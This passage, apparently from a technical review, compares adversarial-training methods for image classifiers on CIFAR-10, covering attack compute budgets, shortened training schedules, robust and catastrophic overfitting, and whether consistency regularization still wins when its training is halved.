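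Some defences also optimise at test time, adjusting the input or the network for each new image. Croce, Gowal and colleagues (2022) tested a range of these in *Evaluating the Adversarial Robustness of Adaptive Test-time Defenses*. None improved significantly on ordinary fixed models, and some weakened the underlying model while adding computation at inference. A comparison at equal training cost would not count this extra computation, so a paper on such a defence should also report how much computation inference requires.

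### The attacker's budget

Researchers should not count the compute they use to attack a finished model towards its training budget, because the attack is part of the evaluation. They also should not automatically use the same amount of attack compute for every defence. Robust accuracy is meant to measure accuracy under the worst allowed perturbation, however long that perturbation takes to find. With equal attack compute, a model that is slow to run is attacked for fewer steps, and its defence may look stronger for that reason alone.

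The network of Mądry and colleagues scored about four points higher under PGD-7 than under PGD-20. If attacks were limited to the same total compute, a defence that roughly tripled the compute needed for each attack step would face 7 steps instead of 20. It could therefore score about four points higher without being any more robust.

Bakiskan and colleagues had to deal with this problem, because a backward pass through their defence costs 5.4 times as much as one through their adversarially trained baselines. The defence is also random, so a good attack must average the gradient over many runs at each step. They estimated the cost of an attack as

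$$C = b \times S \times R \times M$$

where b is the cost of one backward pass, S the number of steps, R the number of restarts from new random points, and M the number of runs averaged at each step. The strongest attacks on the baselines used 100 steps and 50 restarts, or 5,000 backward passes. The attack on their own defence used 20 steps, one restart and 40 runs per step. That is 800 backward passes, which cost as much as 4,320 passes through a baseline. The two budgets are similar, but the new defence faced a fifth as many steps and only one restart.

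They then raised each setting in turn to see whether the limited budget had protected the defence:

| Attack on the defence | Attack compute | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Default | 1× | 39.53% |
| 100 runs averaged per step | 2.5× | 39.25% |
| 100 steps | 5× | 38.93% |
| 10 restarts | 10× | 39.38% |

The largest drop was 0.6 points, so the original limit had little effect on the result, at least for this kind of attack. They did not raise all three settings together. In any case, the defence scored below the baselines, which scored between 42% and 46%.

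The choice of attack mattered far more than the amount of compute it used. When Bakiskan and colleagues attacked their defence directly, its robust accuracy was 61.28%, about 19 points above the PGD-trained baseline. The defence's accuracy fell to 39.53% when they transferred perturbations from a second version of the system, which had a decoder trained to reconstruct the original image. Habibi and colleagues saw a similar but smaller effect. Their model scored 76.63% under a version of AutoAttack for randomised defences, but 70.59% on images prepared against an ordinary ResNet-50. More steps of a badly suited attack may therefore reveal very little, and researchers should try different attacks before they conclude that accuracy has stopped falling.

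For some purposes, the resources an attack requires do matter. Real attackers have limited resources, so a defence that makes every successful attack require a thousand times more may be worth having even if it makes none of them impossible. Ehghaghi and colleagues, who study language models, propose plotting the attacker's success rate against the FLOPs used in the attack. A defence that only slows the attacker down shifts the curve to the right, while one that stops some attacks altogether also lowers the level at which the curve flattens.

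## What happens to robust accuracy when training steps are halved?

The effect of halving the number of epochs on robust accuracy depends on the amount of training data and the length of the original run. With only the 50,000 CIFAR-10 training images, cutting a PGD-10 run from 200 epochs to 100 lowers robust accuracy by about one point, but cutting from 400 to 200 raises it slightly. With 20 million generated images, halving a run of 800 to 2,400 epochs lowers robust accuracy by 0.7 to 1.8 points.

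These figures come from two ablations, experiments that change one setting and keep the others fixed. In *Uncovering the Limits of Adversarial Training against Norm-Bounded Adversarial Examples*, Gowal, Qin and colleagues (2020) trained WideResNet-28-10 with PGD-10 for 50 to 800 epochs. In one series they used only the CIFAR-10 images. In the other, half of every batch came from 500,000 extra photographs that an ordinary classifier had labelled. They timed the usual two learning-rate drops in proportion to the length of each run, kept the checkpoint that did best on held-out images, and tested it with attacks about as strong as AutoAttack.

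Wang, Pang and colleagues (2023), in *Better Diffusion Models Further Improve Adversarial Training*, trained the same type of network with TRADES for up to 2,400 epochs, averaging the weights and gradually lowering the learning rate. They added 20 million images from a diffusion model, an image generator that turns noise into a picture over many steps. In both papers, an epoch is 50,000 images regardless of the dataset's size, so halving the epochs halves the training compute.

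| Source | Extra images | Epochs | Robust accuracy | Change in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gowal and colleagues | None | 400 to 200 | 50.16% to 50.80% | +0.64 |
| Gowal and colleagues | None | 200 to 100 | 50.80% to 49.89% | −0.91 |
| Gowal and colleagues | None | 100 to 50 | 49.89% to 47.25% | −2.64 |
| Wang and colleagues | None | 800 to 400 | 53.13% to 54.57% | +1.44 |
| Gowal and colleagues | 500,000 photographs | 800 to 400 | 56.98% to 58.41% | +1.43 |
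| Gowal and colleagues | 500,000 photographs | 400 to 200 | 58.41% to 57.37% | −1.04 |
| Gowal and colleagues | 500,000 photographs | 200 to 100 | 57.37% to 53.20% | −4.17 |
| Wang and colleagues | 20 million generated | 2,400 to 1,200 | 67.30% to 66.60% | −0.70 |
| Wang and colleagues | 20 million generated | 1,600 to 800 | 67.10% to 65.63% | −1.47 |
| Wang and colleagues | 20 million generated | 800 to 400 | 65.63% to 63.84% | −1.79 |

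The rows with 20 million images use the last checkpoint, which was within 0.3 points of the best one in every run. All other rows use the best checkpoint.

Among the lengths tested, robust accuracy was highest at 200 epochs with CIFAR-10 alone and at 400 with the extra photographs. With 20 million generated images, it was still rising slowly at 2,400 epochs. Below these lengths, each further halving lowers robust accuracy more than the one before. In the scaling studies, doubling the compute added roughly 0.4 to 1.3 points. Halving a long run loses about that much, but halving an already short run loses several times more.

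The smallest changes in the table are not much larger than the variation between repeated runs. Gowal and colleagues trained their two standard settings (200 epochs without extra images and 400 with them) ten times each, and the results varied by 0.23 and 0.25 points respectively. Each of their other figures comes from the better of two runs, chosen on held-out images. Wang and colleagues could not repeat every experiment, but five runs of a similar setting varied by 0.12 points.

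The ablations date from 2020 and 2023, and better generators or larger networks may have moved the point at which extra epochs stop helping.

### Fewer updates with the same number of passes

Using larger batches reduces only the number of weight updates, so it can show whether robust accuracy drops at 100 epochs because there are fewer updates. Gowal and colleagues doubled the batch size from 128 images to 256 and kept 200 epochs, which halved the updates from about 78,000 to 39,000. Robust accuracy fell from 50.80% to 50.74%. With batches of 512 and a higher learning rate, it was 51.68% after a quarter as many updates.

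Wang and colleagues trained for 400 epochs with 5 million generated images and raised the batch size from 128 to 2,048. This cut the number of updates to a sixteenth, but robust accuracy rose from 63.90% to 65.50%. The number of updates therefore seems to matter little by itself, at least within this range. A 100-epoch run probably does worse than a 200-epoch run because the network trains on half as many attacked images.

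### Robust overfitting

Longer training can reduce robust accuracy because of robust overfitting. In the 200-epoch runs of Rice and colleagues, robust accuracy on test images jumps when the learning rate drops at epoch 100, peaks shortly afterwards and then declines. Most of the second half of the run therefore makes the network less robust, although it uses as much compute as the first half.

Robust accuracy also fell between the best checkpoint and the end of training on other image collections, from 61.0% to 54.4% on SVHN (photographs of house numbers) and from 28.1% to 21.4% on CIFAR-100 (images in 100 classes). For ImageNet, a collection of larger photographs, Rice and colleagues continued training a finished model at a limit of 4/255. Its robust accuracy fell from 37.3% to an average of 14.5%, with large swings from one epoch to the next.

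Researchers still disagree about the cause, but a common explanation is that the training set is too small. Wang and colleagues found strong support for this when they varied the number of generated images in 400-epoch runs:

| Generated images | Epoch of best checkpoint | Robust accuracy, best | Robust accuracy, last |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 91 | 54.37% | 45.29% |
| 50,000 | 171 | 55.71% | 48.85% |
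| 100,000 | 274 | 58.85% | 53.42% |
| 200,000 | 365 | 59.91% | 59.11% |
| 500,000 | 395 | 62.76% | 62.77% |
| 20 million | 399 | 64.27% | 64.16% |

With no generated images, robust test accuracy peaked before a quarter of the run was over, then declined. By the last epoch, robust accuracy was nearly 60 points higher on training images than on test images. With more generated images the peak came later, and with 500,000 there was no decline. Halving a long run therefore helps when there is little data, because the later epochs do harm, but hurts when there is enough data for those epochs to be useful.

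How often each image appears in training explains much of the difference. In a 200-epoch run on CIFAR-10 alone, every training image appears 200 times. In the runs with 20 million generated images, each epoch draws 10,000 original images and 40,000 generated ones, so 400 epochs draw 16 million generated images, fewer than the collection holds, and 2,400 epochs use each one about five times on average. In the 800-epoch run of Gowal and colleagues, each of the 500,000 extra photographs appeared about 40 times. That may be why their longest run lost accuracy, although they also used a different loss and no weight averaging.

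On CIFAR-10 only, Rice and colleagues tried other ways to prevent the decline, including cutout, which blanks out a square of each image, and mixup, which blends pairs of images. With PreAct-ResNet-18, cutout ended at 51.2% robust accuracy and mixup at 50.9%, compared with 53.1% for early stopping, which means keeping the checkpoint that does best on held-out images. Adding 500,000 photographs and stopping early gave 59.8%, the only clear improvement over early stopping alone.

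Robust overfitting limits the useful number of epochs but not the useful size of the network. Rice and colleagues saw robust overfitting at every width they tested, but the best checkpoints of wider networks were more robust. Doubling the width of WideResNet-28-10 raised the best robust accuracy from 56.8% to 58.2%, though it roughly quadrupled the compute per pass. Extra compute can therefore improve the accuracy of a baseline that has already trained for 200 epochs on CIFAR-10 if it is used for a larger network, whereas another 200 epochs would probably not help.

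### Early stopping and the lead of TRADES

Early stopping changes the ranking of defences as well as their scores. Zhang and colleagues reported about 56.6% robust accuracy for TRADES, which looked like a large improvement over plain adversarial training. Rice and colleagues then got 57.7% against the same 20-step attack by training a WideResNet-28-10 with plain PGD and taking the best checkpoint.

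The published TRADES result benefited from early stopping. According to the TRADES paper, the learning rate drops at epochs 75 and 90 of a 100-epoch run, but the public code stops at epoch 76, one epoch after the first drop. When Rice and colleagues repeated the experiment, epoch 76 was the best of all 100 epochs. They also trained TRADES for 200 epochs and tested it with a slightly stronger attack. Its robust accuracy fell from 55.0% at the best checkpoint to 49.4% at the end. Comparing a TRADES model stopped at its peak with a plain model trained to the end of its schedule mostly measures the effect of stopping at different points.

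Gowal and colleagues stopped both methods early and found that TRADES reached 51.91% robust accuracy, compared with 50.80% for plain adversarial training. TRADES had a similar lead when they added the extra photographs. Rice and colleagues found no such difference, possibly because Gowal and colleagues tested with stronger attacks. The lead of about one point is much smaller than the one TRADES appears to have over a plain model that has overfitted, and TRADES needs about one more pass per update.

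### Compressed and truncated schedules

There are two ways to shorten a 200-epoch run to 100 epochs. A truncated run keeps the original schedule and stops at epoch 100. A compressed run moves the learning-rate drops to epochs 50 and 75, so it completes the whole schedule in half the epochs.

| Run | Epochs at rate 0.1 | Epochs at rate 0.01 | Epochs at rate 0.001 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full, 200 epochs | 100 | 50 | 50 |
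| Truncated at epoch 100 | 100 | 0 | 0 |
| Compressed to 100 epochs | 50 | 25 | 25 |

Both shorter runs use the same compute, but the truncated run stops just before the jump in robust accuracy that follows the first learning-rate drop. It therefore understates the method's performance, as do the unfinished baseline runs that Kaddour and colleagues criticised. If a defence doubles the compute per update, as consistency regularization does by attacking two altered copies of every image, a fair test at half the epochs needs a compressed schedule.

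Rice and colleagues measured what happens when only the first drop moves. They trained PreAct-ResNet-18 with the drop at different epochs and recorded the best checkpoint:

| Epoch of first drop | Best robust accuracy |
|---|---|
| 60 | 52.6% |
| 70 | 52.7% |
| 80 | 53.1% |
| 90 | 52.7% |
| 100 | 53.3% |

The best checkpoint usually comes soon after the learning rate drops, so a researcher who stops when held-out accuracy begins to fall would use around 40% less compute by dropping the rate at epoch 60 instead of epoch 100. Robust accuracy would be 0.7 points lower, close to the 0.9 points that Gowal and colleagues lost by compressing the whole schedule from 200 epochs to 100.

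The epoch at which accuracy peaks is hard to predict exactly. In a 200-epoch run by Gowal and colleagues that took about 90 minutes, accuracy on held-out images peaked after 75 minutes, which would be around epoch 167, after the second learning-rate drop. When Wang and colleagues trained without generated images, the peak came at epoch 86 of 400 and epoch 88 of 800, so doubling the planned length hardly moved it. A researcher who wants to save training time by stopping early therefore has to test the model during training. If the researcher trains for all 200 epochs and then picks the model from epoch 105, the training budget should include all 200.

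The shape of the learning rate schedule can matter more than its length. Gowal and colleagues replaced the two sudden drops in learning rate with a smooth cosine decline, and robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 alone fell from 50.80% to 47.49%. That loss is almost as large as the loss from training for a quarter of the time. With extra photographs, the difference was only half a point. A paper that both shortens the baseline's training and changes the shape of its schedule could therefore attribute a three-point loss to the smaller budget when the new schedule caused it.

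Gupta and colleagues provide a further test of shorter runs. Their normal schedule had 155 epochs, with drops at epochs 100, 105 and 150 for the WideResNet and at 100 and 150 for the smaller networks. They also stopped plain adversarial training after the first drop, once the loss on unaltered test images had levelled off:

| Network | Full run | Stopped early | Robust accuracy, full run | Robust accuracy, stopped early |
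|---|---|---|---|---|
| WideResNet-28-10 | 14.7 hours | 10.9 hours | 48.5% | 49.2% |
| ResNet-50 | 6.8 hours | 5.0 hours | 41.0% | 42.3% |
| ResNet-18 | 2.5 hours | 1.9 hours | 37.0% | 40.6% |

Stopping early saved about a quarter of the time and improved all three networks. The stopping point was chosen using the test images, which may have inflated the gains. This bias is probably small, since Rice and colleagues lost only 0.2 points when they chose the checkpoint with 1,000 held-out training images instead.

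Gupta and colleagues then compressed the WideResNet schedule, roughly halving the number of epochs and making the learning-rate drops earlier. This cut plain adversarial training from 14.7 hours to 9.5, or by about a third. They report that the new schedule gave "almost 2%" higher robust accuracy than regular adversarial training, but do not make clear whether the plain baseline gained this much or only their own method did. A gain for the baseline would fit the other evidence, since the original run was long enough to overfit.

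### Halving the attack steps

The other way to save compute is to keep all the weight updates and use a shorter attack for each one. Gowal and colleagues trained with 1 to 16 attack steps, for 200 epochs on CIFAR-10 alone and for 400 epochs with the extra photographs. They used larger steps in shorter attacks so that these could still reach the limit of 8/255.

| Attack steps | Passes per update | Robust accuracy, CIFAR-10 only | Robust accuracy, extra photographs |
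|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 17 | 51.31% | 58.87% |
| 10 | 11 | 50.80% | 58.41% |
| 8 | 9 | 50.05% | 57.93% |
| 4 | 5 | 47.91% | 55.49% |
| 2 | 3 | 47.75% | 53.93% |
| 1 | 2 | 33.48% | 41.79% |

On CIFAR-10 alone, going from 16 attack steps to 8 lowers robust accuracy by 1.26 points and cuts the number of passes by almost half. Going from 8 to 4 lowers accuracy by another 2.14 points, although the paper's text gives 2.59. Going from 4 to 2 barely lowers it on CIFAR-10 alone, but lowers it by 1.56 points with the extra photographs. Accuracy collapses when training uses a single attack step.

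A shorter attack also produces easier training images, which changes the balance between robust accuracy and accuracy on unaltered images. On CIFAR-10 alone, accuracy on unaltered images was 84.85% with ten attack steps and 87.98% with four. The network trained with four steps was less robust, and a comparison that reports only robust accuracy would omit its advantage on unaltered images.

The two ablations together show how to spend a smaller budget. The passes in this table are per image over the whole run, counting one epoch as one use of each image:

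| Data | Budget | Fewer epochs | Fewer attack steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 only | About half | PGD-10, 100 epochs, 1,100 passes: 49.89% | PGD-4, 200 epochs, 1,000 passes: 47.91% |
| CIFAR-10 only | About a quarter | PGD-10, 50 epochs, 550 passes: 47.25% | PGD-2, 200 epochs, 600 passes: 47.75% |
| Extra photographs | About half | PGD-10, 200 epochs, 2,200 passes: 57.37% | PGD-4, 400 epochs, 2,000 passes: 55.49% |
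| Extra photographs | About a quarter | PGD-10, 100 epochs, 1,100 passes: 53.20% | PGD-2, 400 epochs, 1,200 passes: 53.93% |

At half the budget, it is better to train for fewer epochs with the ten-step attack than to shorten the attack. This gives about two points more robust accuracy in both settings, though it uses 10% more passes. At a quarter of the budget, the two options are about equal. The shorter attack leads by 0.5 to 0.7 points, but it uses 9% more passes, or about 22% more FLOPs if the attack steps skip the weight gradients.

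These comparisons combine results from separate ablations that each changed only one setting, so a combination such as PGD-7 for 150 epochs might beat both options. Most of the figures come from two runs each, so the two-point difference at half the budget is more reliable than the smaller reversal at a quarter.

When training on CIFAR-10 alone with more than the usual 2,200 passes per image, longer attacks are also better than more epochs. PGD-16 for 200 epochs reached 51.31% robust accuracy with 3,400 passes, while PGD-10 for 400 epochs reached 50.16% with 4,400.

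Gupta and colleagues left out the attack in the early epochs instead of shortening every attack. Their method, delayed adversarial training, starts with unaltered images and switches to PGD-10 when the training loss levels off. They chose this because attacks against the early weights hardly affect the finished network. On WideResNet-28-10, the method cut training time from 14.7 hours to 7.8 and raised robust accuracy from 48.5% to 49.7%. The switch has to come before the first learning-rate drop, since the network adapts poorly to attacked images afterwards.

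Part of that improvement may come from less overfitting, so the comparison is fairer when both methods use early stopping. Delayed training then scored 4.4 points higher than plain training on WideResNet-28-10 and 0.5 higher on ResNet-18, but 0.7 lower on ResNet-50. The accuracy gain is therefore uncertain. The time saving is much clearer, because the early-stopped delayed runs took less than half as long as the early-stopped plain runs on all three networks.

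### Catastrophic overfitting

Single-step training can fail suddenly, a problem called catastrophic overfitting. The network still classifies images correctly under the single-step attack it trained on, but its accuracy under PGD falls to almost zero. This probably explains why Gowal and colleagues got a low result with one attack step in their ablation. They used a step size of 10/255. Wong and colleagues had reached 46.06% with that step size, but in a much shorter run. When Rice and colleagues used it with a 200-epoch schedule, the network eventually collapsed, and they had to reduce the step size to 7/255. The 33.48% in the ablation may come from a checkpoint saved before such a collapse, because selection on held-out images would have discarded later checkpoints.

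A single-step attack works only if the loss keeps growing in the direction of the gradient. During a collapse, the loss surface develops a sharp peak partway along that direction. The single large step overshoots the peak and lands where the loss is low, so the training images become easy to classify. PGD takes smaller steps and can still find the peak.

The collapse can take less than one epoch. Lin, Yu and Liu (2023), in *Eliminating Catastrophic Overfitting Via Abnormal Adversarial Examples Regularization*, tracked a single-step training run with a perturbation limit of 16/255. In the ninth epoch, robust accuracy fell from its peak to nearly 0% within 18 weight updates. At the same time, the number of training images whose loss went down after the attack rose from 0 to 70.

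A few of these failed attacks had appeared before the collapse. Lin and colleagues argue that training on them distorts the loss surface further, which makes more attacks fail. Removing the failed attacks from training only delayed the collapse. Penalising their number and how strongly they changed the network's outputs prevented it in the group's tests.

Robust overfitting shows up only on test images, but after a catastrophic collapse, the model misclassifies even training images under a stronger attack. Researchers can therefore detect a collapse by running PGD on a batch of training images, which takes very little compute, as Rice and colleagues point out. Training with two attack steps does not always prevent a collapse. *Make Some Noise* (de Jorge, Bibi and colleagues, 2022) reports that PGD-2 training collapsed at perturbation limits larger than 8/255.

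de Jorge and colleagues developed N-FGSM to make single-step training more reliable. For a limit of 8/255, they first add random noise of up to 16/255 to each pixel value, then take one attack step of 8/255. They do not cut the result back to the limit, because that would undo part of the attack step. At 8/255, plain FGSM training ended with 0% robust accuracy, while N-FGSM reached 48.12% after 30 epochs on PreAct-ResNet-18. These figures are averages of three runs under a 50-step PGD attack with ten restarts. Under AutoAttack, N-FGSM scored 44.36%.

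They also tried the long schedule of Rice and colleagues with both N-FGSM and GradAlign. GradAlign adds a penalty to FGSM training that keeps the loss nearly linear around each image, and it takes about three times as much compute as N-FGSM.

| Method | Short schedule, last checkpoint | Long schedule, best checkpoint | Long schedule, last checkpoint |
|---|---|---|---|
| N-FGSM | 48.12% | 48.48% | 36.56% |
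| GradAlign | 48.14% | 47.86% | 36.17% |

Neither network collapsed in these runs, but robust overfitting lowered the accuracy of both by more than 11 points between the best and last checkpoints of the long schedule. N-FGSM takes 60 passes per image over 30 epochs and 400 over 200 epochs, so the long run used more than six times the compute. It gained 0.36 points, and only with early stopping. Rice and colleagues found something similar with ordinary FGSM training from a random start. A 50-epoch run in which the learning rate rose and then fell to zero ended at 46.8%, slightly above the 46.3% at the best checkpoint of a 200-epoch run.

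The short schedules work only if their length suits the method. Rice and colleagues warn that too few epochs produce a weaker final model and too many cause overfitting. Other settings may also need to change with the schedule's length. GradAlign collapsed under the long schedule with its recommended penalty weight of 0.2, and de Jorge and colleagues had to raise the weight to 0.632 to get the results in the table. Researchers who gave GradAlign the longer schedule without retuning it would have measured a robust accuracy near zero and might have blamed the method.

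## Does a defence that doubles the cost still win after its training is halved?

Consistency regularization roughly doubles the compute of adversarial training because it attacks two altered copies of every image instead of one. *Consistency Regularization for Adversarial Robustness* (Tack, Yu et al., 2021) introduced the method and also tested it with half the usual number of epochs, which brings the compute back to that of plain adversarial training. The halved run was almost as robust as the full one. It beat plain training by about 11, 3 or 1 points under the same attack, depending on which version of plain training is the baseline.

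### Two attacked copies of every image

Data augmentation alters the training images at random, so the network rarely sees exactly the same picture twice. Adversarial training on CIFAR-10 normally uses only random crops and horizontal flips. Tack and colleagues add cutout and AutoAugment. AutoAugment is a set of stronger changes, such as changes to colour and contrast, that an automatic search had selected for ordinary training.

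For each training image x with label y, the program draws two random augmentations, T₁ and T₂, and applies them to get two different copies. It attacks each copy separately with PGD-10, which gives two perturbations, δ₁ and δ₂. The loss is then

$$\frac{1}{2}\sum_{i=1}^{2} L(\theta,\, T_i(x)+\delta_i,\, y) \;+\; \lambda\, \mathrm{JS}\big(\hat f(T_1(x)+\delta_1),\ \hat f(T_2(x)+\delta_2)\big)$$

The first part is the usual adversarial loss, averaged over the copies. The second part penalises any difference between the network's predictions for the copies. JS is the Jensen-Shannon divergence, which is the mean of the KL divergences of the two sets of probabilities from their average. It is zero when the predictions are identical. The weight λ is 1 in most of the experiments.

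Suppose the network classifies two attacked copies of a cat photograph. It gives the first copy probabilities of 0.6 for cat, 0.3 for dog and 0.1 for frog, and the second 0.6, 0.1 and 0.3. The usual loss is the same for both because it depends only on the probability of the correct label. The Jensen-Shannon term is 0.052, and the network can lower it only by making the two predictions agree about the wrong classes. Before comparing the predictions, the program sharpens them (the hat on f) by squaring the probabilities and rescaling them to add up to 1. In this example, sharpening raises the term to 0.080.

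Tack and colleagues argue that the wrong classes carry useful information. In 77.45% of successful attacks on their network, it predicted the wrong class that it had ranked highest for the unaltered image. They also tested an older form of consistency regularization, which compares the predictions for the two copies before the attack. That lowered robust accuracy under PGD-100 from 55.18% to 53.11%, while comparing the predictions for the attacked copies raised it to 56.38%.

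### Half the epochs, the same number of passes

With two copies, each image needs 22 passes per epoch instead of 11. The Jensen-Shannon term adds almost nothing, since it compares only ten probabilities per copy. With the usual batches of 128 images, the budgets are:

| Run | Passes per image per epoch | Passes per image in total | Attacked copies per image | Weight updates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
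| Plain training, 200 epochs | 11 | 2,200 | 200 | 78,200 |
| Consistency, 200 epochs | 22 | 4,400 | 400 | 78,200 |
| Consistency, 100 epochs | 22 | 2,200 | 200 | 39,100 |

The halved run uses as many passes as plain training, and as many FLOPs, because both methods take ten attack steps for every weight pass. It makes half as many weight updates, but each update uses 256 attacked images instead of 128. Tack and colleagues don't report training times. Processing both copies at once would need about twice the memory.

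All the results for consistency regularization in the next table come from PreAct-ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10:

| Epochs | PGD-100 | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|
| 200 | 56.38% | 48.57% |
| 100 | 56.10% | 48.50% |

Halving the training lowered robust accuracy by 0.28 points under PGD-100 and 0.07 under AutoAttack. When Tack and colleagues repeated the 200-epoch training with five random seeds, the standard deviations were 0.22 and 0.14 points, respectively. With that spread, two runs of the same setting would differ by about 0.25 and 0.16 points on average, so the losses from halving are within the ordinary variation between runs.

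Halving the training may lower accuracy under AutoAttack by somewhat more than 0.07 points, however. The 200-epoch run in the table scored below the five-seed average of 48.87%, and the halved run is 0.37 points below that average. Tack and colleagues report only one run at 100 epochs, and a few more would show whether halving lowers accuracy by a few tenths of a point or not at all.

Either way, the drop is smaller than the 0.91-point drop that Gowal and colleagues found when they halved plain training. This is probably because the halved consistency run still trains on 200 attacked copies of every image, like a full-length plain run with larger batches.

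### Three versions of plain training

Whether the halved run wins depends on which plain-training result it is compared with, and Tack and colleagues report several. The first two baselines below use only crops and flips, the third adds cutout, and the fourth uses the same augmentation as the new method. All four trained for 200 epochs, so they have the same budget as the halved run.

| Baseline | PGD-100 | Lead of the halved run | AutoAttack | Lead of the halved run |
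|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain, last checkpoint | 44.86% | 11.24 | 40.43% | 8.07 |
| Plain, best checkpoint | 52.67% | 3.43 | 47.63% | 0.87 |
| Plain with cutout, last checkpoint | 49.95% | 6.15 | Not reported | Unknown |
| Plain with AutoAugment, last checkpoint | 55.18% | 0.92 | Not reported | Unknown |

Changing the baseline from the first row to the last reduces the lead under PGD-100 by more than ten points, while halving the training reduces it by 0.28. Most of the apparent gain comes from augmentation, which is a more important problem than the doubled computation. Switching from crops and flips to AutoAugment raised plain training's score by 10.32 points without adding any passes. At full length, the second copy and the Jensen-Shannon term together added another 1.20 points.

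The 0.92-point lead in the last row is the best measure of what the new idea contributes at equal compute, because both runs use the same augmentation and 2,200 passes per image. It is about three times the typical variation between two single runs, so it is probably real under PGD-100. It could shrink with early stopping, since the table gives only the last checkpoint of the AutoAugment run.

Tack and colleagues selected the best checkpoints by their accuracy under PGD-10. They set aside no validation images, so they must have used the test images, which slightly inflates the results. The figures for consistency regularization at 200 epochs are from the last checkpoint, and those at 100 epochs presumably are too. The comparison in the second row is therefore a little unfair to the halved run. At 200 epochs, the method's best checkpoint scored 49.05% under AutoAttack, about half a point above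 its last. Someone who has no validation images may reasonably prefer a method whose last checkpoint is safe to use, but the advantage is convenience, and AutoAugment provides most of it too.

### The missing AutoAttack result

The halved run's lead over the best checkpoint of plain training shrinks from 3.43 points under PGD-100 to 0.87 under AutoAttack, because the halved run's score drops by 7.60 points and the checkpoint's by only 5.04. The halved run also leads plain training with AutoAugment by 0.92 points under PGD-100, but that result can't settle which of the two is more robust. If plain training with AutoAugment also dropped by 7.60 points, it would score 47.58% under AutoAttack and stay 0.92 points behind. If it dropped by only 5.04, it would score 50.14% and beat the halved run by 1.64 points.

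Another experiment by Tack and colleagues shows how misleading PGD can be here. When they added a consistency term to TRADES using the KL divergence instead of the Jensen-Shannon divergence, robust accuracy rose from 50.83% to 53.58% under PGD-100 but fell from 46.32% to 43.25% under AutoAttack. The network's predictions had become much less confident, which they suspect made it vulnerable to AutoAttack. Running AutoAttack on the existing AutoAugment model would have required no new training.

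A later paper reports this baseline for a larger network. *AROID* (2023) gives AutoAttack results for plain PGD-10 training with AutoAugment on WideResNet-34-10, averaged over three runs. Tack and colleagues trained the same type of network with consistency regularization, but only for the full 200 epochs:

| Source | Method | Passes per image | Best checkpoint | Last checkpoint |
|---|---|---|---|---|
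| Tack and colleagues | Plain | 2,200 | 51.24% | 45.62% |
| Tack and colleagues | Consistency | 4,400 | 54.08% | 52.36% |
| *AROID* | Plain | 2,200 | 52.26% | 46.6% |
| *AROID* | Plain with AutoAugment | 2,200 | 54.60% | 54.0% |

Plain training with AutoAugment scored higher than consistency regularization at both checkpoints, with half the passes. Part of the difference comes from the setups, because the plain networks in *AROID* were already about one point more robust. Relative to each paper's own plain baseline, consistency regularization gained 0.5 points more at the best checkpoint, and AutoAugment gained about 0.7 more at the last. The two are therefore roughly equal on this network, so these results don't justify the extra passes that consistency regularization needs.

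The same paper's own method also uses additional compute, for a second network that learns which augmentations to apply to each image as training proceeds. The method takes at most 43.6% more computation than plain training, and the classifier reached 55.91% at its best checkpoint and 55.0% at its last.

### Does AutoAugment really help?

Researchers disagree about whether AutoAugment helps adversarial training. Li and Spratling (2023), in *Data Augmentation Alone Can Improve Adversarial Training*, agree with Tack and colleagues that augmentation alone can make a network significantly more robust. But Addepalli, Jain and Babu (2022), in *Efficient and Effective Augmentation Strategy for Adversarial Training*, found that switching from crops and flips to AutoAugment lowered robust accuracy from 50.00% to 48.11% on ResNet-18 and from 55.58% to 53.99% on WideResNet-34-10.

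The training loss may explain the disagreement. Addepalli and colleagues used a loss based on TRADES, and Tack and colleagues also saw no benefit from AutoAugment when training with TRADES. Their accuracy under AutoAttack was 46.32% with crops and flips and 46.03% with AutoAugment. They suggest that the heavily altered images are too hard for TRADES and make the network's predictions less confident. Weight averaging may also matter. Addepalli and colleagues averaged the weights during training, which reduces robust overfitting and so leaves less of it for augmentation to reduce.

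The timing of augmentation also matters, and in one case changing it helped the baseline more than the new defence did. When Tack and colleagues trained TRADES with crops and flips for 100 epochs and AutoAugment for the rest, it reached 48.50% under AutoAttack. That is 0.82 points more than TRADES with consistency regularization scored at its last checkpoint, although the consistency run used about twice the compute.

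### Other losses and datasets

Tack and colleagues tested the halved schedule only with the plain adversarial loss, on one network and one dataset. Their full-length results show where a halved run could plausibly win. The next table gives the gain in AutoAttack accuracy from adding consistency regularization to each loss, with 200 epochs of training either way. MART is similar to TRADES but gives more weight to images the network misclassifies.

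| Dataset and network | Loss | Gain at last checkpoint | Gain at best checkpoint |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, PreAct-ResNet-18 | Plain | 8.14 | 1.42 |
| CIFAR-10, PreAct-ResNet-18 | TRADES | 1.36 | −0.31 |
| CIFAR-10, PreAct-ResNet-18 | MART | 5.45 | 2.21 |
| CIFAR-10, WideResNet-34-10 | Plain | 6.74 | 2.84 |
| CIFAR-10, WideResNet-34-10 | TRADES | 5.77 | 0.09 |
| CIFAR-10, WideResNet-34-10 | MART | 7.45 | 2.71 |
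| CIFAR-100, PreAct-ResNet-18 | Plain | 4.70 | 0.14 |
| Tiny-ImageNet, PreAct-ResNet-18 | Plain | 6.06 | 0.87 |

In three of the eight settings, including both with TRADES, the method shows no clear gain under early stopping even with twice the compute, so it is unlikely to win there with its training halved. The gains with MART and with plain training on the WideResNet are large enough to remain if halving causes only a small loss, but these baselines did not use AutoAugment.

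Zhang, Gao and colleagues (2022), in *Alleviating Robust Overfitting of Adversarial Training With Consistency Regularization*, reran the method on ResNet-18 and found a similar pattern. At the best checkpoint, accuracy under AutoAttack was 49.16% with consistency regularization and 46.96% with plain training. Adding the method to TRADES gave 49.34%, slightly below the 49.57% of TRADES alone. The rerun confirms that the method improves on early-stopped plain training. It did not test a halved schedule or plain training with AutoAugment.

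It also includes a form of consistency that takes less compute. Zhang, Gao and colleagues use a running average of the network's weights as a teacher. They penalise differences between the network's prediction for the attacked image and the teacher's prediction for the unaltered one. This requires only one attack per image and a forward computation through the teacher, so it takes little more compute than plain training. The method reached 50.75% under AutoAttack, 1.59 points above the version with two attacks. The group that proposed the method also reported this result, so an independent test would be useful.

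### Adversarial weight perturbation

Tack and colleagues also compared their method with adversarial weight perturbation (AWP), which Wu, Xia and Wang introduced in *Adversarial Weight Perturbation Helps Robust Generalization* (2020). AWP attacks the weights as well as the images. The aim is to find weights that still work well when changed slightly, because such changes tend to raise the loss steeply in networks that overfit.

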